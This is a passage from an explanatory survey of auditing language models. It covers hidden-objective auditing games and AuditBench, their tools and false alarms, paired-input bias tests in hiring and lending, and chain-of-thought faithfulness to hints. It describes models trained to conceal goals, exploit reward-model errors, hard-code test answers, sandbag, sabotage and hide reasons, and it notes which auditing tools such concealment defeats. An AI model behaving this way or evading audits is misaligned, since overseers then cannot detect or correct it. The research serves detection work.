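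The same could work for fairness. If a draft formula had a tolerance on income, a program could show the compliance officer a man just below the lender's cut-off and a woman just above it, and explain that the formula counts the lender's different decisions about them as discrimination. Most officers would see that the tolerance was a mistake. It would be much harder to measure how many mistakes they still missed, because fairness in lending has no exact rules like those for winning capture the flag, which let Siu and colleagues mark their participants' answers.

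## Experiments with hidden behaviours planted in language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have an undesirable behaviour and conceal it. A second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Because the first team planted the behaviour, it can check whether the second team's answer is right.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran a prominent game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted the objective of exploiting systematic mistakes in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They trained their model on invented documents about 52 supposed mistakes, such as giving high scores to recipes that include chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and answers that end by recommending a film. Further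 training taught the model to write answers like these and to hide the reason. One of the 52 mistakes was giving a very low score to any answer that admits to such flaws, so the model had to hide its objective to pursue it fully.

Three of the four teams found the objective, using several techniques. Szablewski and colleagues specifically mention sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. The model's text also contained clues. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the mistakes. The figure was 11.4% when it continued a third-person passage about "the assistant".

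Those two figures come from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), in which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Both tricks revealed almost nothing in the rebuilt version, but a sparse autoencoder did better. One of its 20 most active features became active when the model exploited a mistake, whether it was adding decimal places or recommending a film. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mostly to technical writing, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what the model was doing, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

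People cannot play the game again once they know the hidden objective, and four teams are too few to compare methods. Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop it.

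Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the game, so an auditor who can only chat with the model is at a serious disadvantage. But the training data included documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited, and an auditor who found these documents had nearly found the answer. A developer whose model has learned an unwanted behaviour by accident will seldom have such documents.

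### The 56 models in AuditBench

AuditBench also uses an AI agent as the auditor, but includes many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each of 14 behaviours and two methods to train the models not to confess to them. Every combination of these gives 56 models, all of which started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. One model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally. Another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. A third, when given an unsolvable programming problem, writes code that returns the expected answers to the tests and presents it as a complete solution.

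Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour through demonstrations by training a model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They planted it through documents by training on 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their hidden behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the first release, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. To reduce this, one language model prompted them for confessions and another rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. Half of the models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half also received the original confessions as examples of what not to write, through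 Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). After KTO, the models trained on documents confessed about 2% of the time and those trained on demonstrations about 1%.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It can give the target model instructions and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it makes its ten guesses, which another language model marks. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 settings: chat alone, and chat with one of 12 extra tools. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model in each setting, for more than 11,000 runs in all.

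Several of the tools are black-box. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer, such as "My hidden goal is to", and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes a message as the user, a role in which it was not trained to keep secrets. With text completion, the target continues a piece of text that is not formatted as a conversation. Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator receives all the results. Petri, a separate auditing program, holds conversations based on 106 prepared scenarios and passes on summaries of the 50 it rates most suspicious.

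The white-box tools work on activations. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, $a$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few parts:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, or feature, that ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as text about government regulation. The number $f_i$ measures how active that feature is, and nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one token. In AuditBench, the investigator receives labels for the most active features on 50 general prompts, after a filter has removed features that look like noise.

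Steering changes the activations instead of describing them. To steer a model towards honesty, Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference at every token while the model wrote:

$$v = a_{\text{honest}} - a_{\text{deceptive}}, \qquad a' = a + 0.75\,v.$$

The investigator sees the steered answer next to the normal one. A second version of the tool uses the difference between answers that begin like a confession and answers that begin in an ordinary way.

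An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from partway through a network into words, as if they came from the last layer.

### Success on documents and on demonstrations

| Tool added to chat | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
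| Petri | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, leads because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%. Since each of the four training combinations has 14 models, this implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations.

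This works because a model asked to continue a piece of text is likely to produce text like its training documents, which in these models describe the hidden behaviour. The method is useful for recovering descriptions of a model from its training documents, but it would not help with a lender's model that marks down applicants for career breaks, because nobody trains such a model on documents describing that behaviour.

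Chat alone rarely exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers. In scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote the user's messages and produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. After SFT, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations.

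White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. One of these models argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. Chat alone revealed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. Scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internals, revealed it in 15.

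The hardest models were those trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, with an average success rate of 22.2%. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results are the most relevant to concerns about models that hide their behaviour well.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They showed the tools' outputs to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the outputs were strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

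One cause is that the investigator often doesn't use the tool, as happened with plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Scaffolding helps because a single request returns up to 100 results, so the investigator doesn't have to write good prompts or make repeated attempts.

A tool can also waste the investigator's time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's summaries helped the investigator find models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone), but reduced its success with models that withhold information to protect animals (from 60 runs to 37). Investigators that read the summaries sent the target about a third as many messages of their own, and half of these investigators used those messages to check ideas from Petri, such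 as self-preservation.

Investigators may also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder produced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the model was trained to grow increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but investigators took it for flattery.

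Hindsight probably explains part of this gap. The programming label is an excellent clue for a judge who already knows that the model cheats on tests, but it would be just as natural in a model that had only seen many programming problems. Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps had the same weakness, since a highlighted hospital tag is informative only if maps of sound models do not highlight it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow, but a clue that fits many behaviours would still be ambiguous.

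Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to avoid the need for interpretation by making the target model describe itself. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies state its own behaviour. AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison. When the weights were added to the rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model, it reported 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2 without them. It never reported that it was trying to please a reward model, so an auditor would have learned about some of its habits but not the aim behind them.

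### False alarms, and a defect that nobody planted

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor reports a problem in a model that has none.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor read what a model had written and either described its hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none. For an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted, the auditor reached the correct conclusion only about half the time (49% with one set of instructions to the model and 53% with another). When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor's accuracy fell to 8%, and it typically described an imaginary plan to maximise user engagement.

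Shenoy and colleagues' tool has a similar problem. It tends to report the kinds of behaviour in its training set even when a model doesn't have them. They tried it on two models from an earlier game about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the new tool, 33.0% of the two models' answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models. The difference is a real signal, but an auditor with only one model and no comparison could not interpret a rate of, say, 25%.

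*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models from the start. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Testing for false alarms as well as misses is better than testing for misses alone, but five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did.

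AuditBench also contained an unintended defect. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the target model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's.

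Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst model, the rate of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Few defects in language models are this well established, because the researchers found the cause, removed it and saw the defect disappear. The scan had flagged other odd behaviours, but none of them recurred reliably in about 17,000 further attempts. An auditor who reported each one after seeing it once would have had the developers investigating problems that hardly ever occur.

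### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

A planted behaviour may be easy to find because of how researchers put it there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. They ran both versions on the same unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations:

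$$\delta = \text{average of } \big(a_{\text{after}}(x) - a_{\text{before}}(x)\big) \text{ over texts } x.$$

Adding a multiple of $\delta$ while the trained model wrote often revealed what the training had been about, even though the texts were unrelated to it. A bias that a model learns from millions of scattered examples may leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that AuditBench's models may, for this reason, be unrealistically easy to audit.

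Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the behaviour into the data that developers of the OLMo model had originally used to teach it which of two answers is better.

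Although the models behaved alike, the tools worked better on some than on others. Activation oracles and steering usually got their lowest or second-lowest scores on models trained by the realistic method. No other ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, tools and base models. Generating new training texts changed the scores even when the behaviour and training method stayed the same.

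Szablewski and colleagues then trained new "student" models on answers from the models with planted behaviours. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original models but only 16.3% on the students. When the original model had learned by comparing pairs of answers, the rate for its students was 5.6%. One possible reason is that the students learned from ordinary-looking answers and never saw the odd texts that researchers write to plant a behaviour.

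This is strong evidence that a tool's score depends partly on how the target model was trained. It is weaker evidence about real defects, because a model that is hard to interpret is not necessarily realistic, and few developers' models acquire their faults from a teacher model fixated on a topic such as submarines. The models tested are also very small by current standards. Even so, any single success rate quoted for a tool now needs to be accompanied by the method used to train the target.

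The usual remedy for readable traces is to mix unrelated material into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that this weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models with and without such mixing. Mixing substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two pairs, substantially raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Wang and colleagues found that, in all six of their comparisons, mixing in chat data had the side effect of making the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's.

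Wang and colleagues also found that planting a behaviour carelessly can make it harder to detect. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore look worse than it is when tested on a model damaged by narrow training.

To study a more realistic fault, researchers planted three biases in models that answer medical questions: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers from each of 163 models and then questioned the model. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. When the auditor could only chat with the model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias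 in its chain of thought, so it could often identify the bias by reading about it there.

The link between realism and signs of bias depended on the bias. Models with the race bias showed more signs of it in their internal activity when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but models with the gender bias showed fewer when they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to correct AuditBench's figures for realism, because the error could go in either direction.

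Testing on behaviours that nobody planted avoids the problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three kinds of activation-reading tool that had helped in auditing games, and none helped.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, had more success with a different idea, which is to measure how easily a model learns a behaviour. They train it on blatant examples but allow only a small, randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change. They then divide the strength of the resulting behaviour by its strength when all of those weights can change:

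$$R = \frac{\text{strength after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength after training all}}.$$

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need fewer changes to display it openly, so its $R$ should be higher. Kane and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this false claim, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claim and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

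The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from, although Kane and colleagues first selected models that clearly showed their planted behaviour. The auditor does not need the prompt that triggers the behaviour, which is an advantage over chatting with the model, but does need examples of the behaviour, and so must already suspect what the model might be doing.

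## Paired-input tests: unfair decisions and unstated reasons

Economists ran paired-input tests on employers long before anyone ran them on AI models. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs that carried distinctively white or Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that CVs with white names received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.

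The economists only had to assume that the name should not affect the decision. They did not have to work out who deserved a callback, so the test cannot measure how well a recruiter chooses candidates. An employer who chooses CVs by their typeface passes, as long as names make no difference.

Models are easier to test this way than people are. An employer who received the same CV twice under two names would probably notice, but a language model can judge each version with no memory of the other.

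### Rules that relate several runs

The name experiment has a general form, which Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, took from research on verifying software. A k-safety property is a rule that relates $k$ runs of one model:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(x_1, \dots, x_k) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k)\big).$$

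$\mathrm{Pre}$ states how the inputs must be related, and $\mathrm{Post}$ states how the outputs must then be related. One example is that if a bank's model refuses someone a loan, it should also refuse the same person with a lower income. Checking this takes two runs, so it is a 2-safety property. Individual fairness is also a 2-safety property. Another example takes 20 runs, in which a program tries to land a simulated spacecraft ten times on ordinary ground and ten times on lower ground. The program should succeed at least as often on the lower ground, because it has more time to land there.

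These rules are useful when nobody can define the right answer. There is no formula for how positive a hotel review is, but adding another guest's complaints to a review should not make it more positive. Christakis and colleagues built a tool that picks inputs, makes the changed versions, runs the model and records every violation. They wrote 12 rules for a network trained on the COMPAS data. One was that a longer list of felonies should not lower the predicted risk. The network violated seven of the 12 rules.

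Rule writers still have to decide which changes should matter, and they can get this wrong. The rule about income works for an ordinary loan, but if a subsidised mortgage has an income ceiling, a lower income can rightly turn a refusal into an approval.

### Counting the decisions that change

Gao and colleagues repeated the name experiment on 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 American job advertisements, a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

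Only the pairs with different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the white name in $b = 953$ of them and only to the Black name in $c = 443$, so the gap is $(953 - 443)/24{,}024$, or 2.1 percentage points. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

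$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186.$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so it does not plausibly explain a value of 186.

Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, whereas ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for either race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but only one of the models tested was released before 2024, and the models differ in much more than their post-training.

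A model can also change many decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had a gap of 3.0 points, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Each of those pairs violates individual fairness. Some may differ only because the model is sensitive to any change of name, which a tester could measure by swapping one white name for another.

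### Gaps that appear in realistic settings

The prompts in these tests were short, and a model that treats names equally in a short prompt may not do so in a longer one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real CVs from IT workers. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little besides the CV, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

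Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open French model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason in writing before they answered removed the gaps, but they came back when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition, they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

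Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's own text, since these might have caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous CVs. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or majority-white (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and region, so the paired CVs differ in more than race.

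The best evidence that race was involved comes from an edit to the models' internal activity. Karvonen and Marks ran each open model on invented scenarios that stated or implied a person's race, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length one. They also computed the midpoint $m$ between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a CV, they replaced each activation $v$ with

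$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u.$$

If Black candidates average 2 along this direction and white candidates average 6, the edit moves everyone to 4. The same procedure works for gender. The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It also shrank the gap between colleges, although nobody had used colleges to find the direction. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. The edit needs white-box access, so an employer who rents a model through the internet cannot make it.

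The paired inputs revealed a bias that an auditor would have missed by reading the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning by keyword and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. This is not surprising, because the prompts told the models not to consider race or gender.

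### Salaries, descriptions and forced choices

Most of these experiments measured who gets an interview, but employers also set pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on both hiring and pay. The models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and rated her as better qualified, but most offered her less money. The pay gap, averaged across industries, was under three cents in the dollar. An auditor who tested only hiring would have reported a bias in favour of women and missed the lower pay offers.

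In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found a similar pay gap in November 2026, though also mostly in older models. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male version had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

Part of that gap has an innocent explanation, because the versions differed in more than gender. To imitate how people often describe men and women, Keita and colleagues might call the man a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". A recruiter could reasonably expect different pay for those two jobs. The researchers therefore gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models then gave the male version a higher estimate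 in the ordinary role, but only one did in the senior role. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the original gap.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Japan that gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female first names. Nothing else in the CVs changed. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, and the difference was significant for four of the five models. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender made little difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but this was almost guaranteed because the two versions were then identical. Real CVs contain other clues to a person's gender, so removing the name from them may be less effective.

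CVs contain clues to ethnic background besides the name. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote CVs that had no names and declared the same language, and varied only a paragraph about community activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

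Chen and Xiao also deliberately produced a false alarm. They showed models two versions of a CV, with and without the extra paragraph, and asked which was better. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first. One ethnic group's resulting selection rate was only 0.39 times the Anglo group's, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. In a separate test with scores out of 100, any ethnic effect common to the models was below 0.13 points.

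This is a good reason to distrust a forced choice, but allowing ties can conceal a slight preference. When an employer has one vacancy and cannot hire both candidates, that preference may decide who gets the job. Yes-or-no tests can also hide preferences. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so those models' decisions could not reveal a preference.

A forced choice can still be informative if the tester balances the order in which the options appear. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had models choose between two candidates 20 times, ten times in each order. They changed one candidate's name and year of graduation, and tested ten models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten models. Some recruiters might defend part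 of this shift, because an older applicant with the same qualifications has had longer to acquire them. Whoever designs the test has to decide whether to allow that defence or require that age make no difference.

Bone and colleagues also measured how often different models reject the same applicants, which a test of one model cannot show. Post-training made the models agree more, mainly about skills and degrees. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. If employers use different models that share a bias, a rejected applicant gains little by applying elsewhere.

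### Searching for biases that nobody has named

In each of these tests, a person chose in advance to test for race, gender or age. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their program looks for unverbalised biases, which are input features that change a model's decisions but do not appear in its stated reasons.

The program groups similar inputs and shows 30 of them to a language model, which suggests features that might affect decisions. For each feature, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and removing it. Another check discards changes that would also alter something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The program then runs the model under test on both versions of many applications and applies McNemar's test to the decisions that differ.

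Testing many features produces some false alarms by chance. With 50 features and the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three would look significant even if none had any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of features, which gives 0.001 in this example. The program starts with a small sample and enlarges it in stages, dropping features that are unlikely to reach significance. It also drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

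They tested seven models on three tasks.

| Task | Applications | Models that favoured women | Models that favoured ethnic minorities | Other biases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Ability in Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3 models), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio disqualifying in one application and said good credit outweighed it in the other. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12% of the cases where its decision changed.

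The loan results include factors that few fairness audits would have checked, such as whether the applicant writes formally. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, so people still have to judge whether each one is unfair. A bank might defend a preference for good English by arguing that borrowers must understand the contract, but poor English is a weak reason to think they will not repay. The search also depends on which biases the language model suggests, so it can miss some, as a human auditor can.

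To measure how often the program misses biases, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by adding instructions to its prompt. The program found 85% of the 40 biases that the model was instructed to hide, and correctly filtered out all 40 that it was instructed to state openly. This is a good detection rate, but the experiment does not show how often the program would report a bias in a model with none, because the model was still biased when it stated its bias openly.

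A serious weakness of the filter for stated reasons is that it counts a feature as mentioned even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often does this. In loan decisions, it called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This is partly why it had few unverbalised biases, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying biases remain. A model that denies using race while using it is arguably less honest than one that never mentions race, yet it does better on this measure.

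### Whether the reasoning admits to a hint

Researchers have studied the same problem by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the model's chain of thought is faithful in this respect only if it acknowledges the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes how these experiments developed. Turpin and colleagues showed that misleading cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues later tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

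Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and opinions they followed to please the user (53.9%).

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. Final answers may also omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

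The figures also depend on which classifier is used to detect acknowledgements. In related work on the same 10,276 changed answers, Young compared three automatic classifiers, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For opinions that a model followed to please the user, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore be due entirely to the choice of classifier.

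It is also unclear how far these results apply to questions without hints. A hint is short and easy to recognise, and a model can learn to mention it. Karvonen and colleagues, whose test of three activation-reading tools came up earlier, cite a training method that improved results by 35 points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Their own attempt at such training shows why a high rate of confession is not enough. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to explain its own behaviour, then asked it why it had given certain answers. When a hint had changed its answer, it cited the hint as its reason 59% of the time, up from 9% before training. But it also cited the hint 58% of the time when it would have given the same answer anyway, so its confessions barely indicated whether the hint had mattered. A much larger model from the same family did better,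 citing the hint 70% of the time when it had changed the answer and 29% of the time when it had not.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study behaviour that nobody planted. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each. A second language model reads the answers and picks out surprising behaviour, then makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the rate of the behaviour. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the second model's explanation.

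In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a short program with a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, max and min, multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it would be from 2 to 9.

Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator changed only the input names, to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" produced it 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did barely helped, and Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time. Gemma was evidently relying on what the names suggested, even when it had done the arithmetic correctly. This is a shortcut in the sense used for images, since the names usually indicate what a function does but don't affect what it computes.

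CHIVE also finds cases where a model's reasoning gives the wrong cause for its choice. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and the stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and after the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. The show was popular, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the original explanation.

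### Three tools that did not help to predict behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether white-box tools help explain behaviour. The predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 15, so that the right answers were clear.

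In some runs, the predictor could also use one of three tools on the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of them improved its predictions on either model tested. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as predictors, and neither more tool calls nor better instructions helped.

The tools' output sometimes corrected a wrong prediction, but about as often it left out what mattered or misled the predictor. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever connected them. For randomNum, a tool might describe Gemma as processing the word "max" and thinking about ranges, which the predictor could already guess from the conversation.

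That may explain why the same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where a planted behaviour can leave traces in unrelated conversations. But in CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks unusual.

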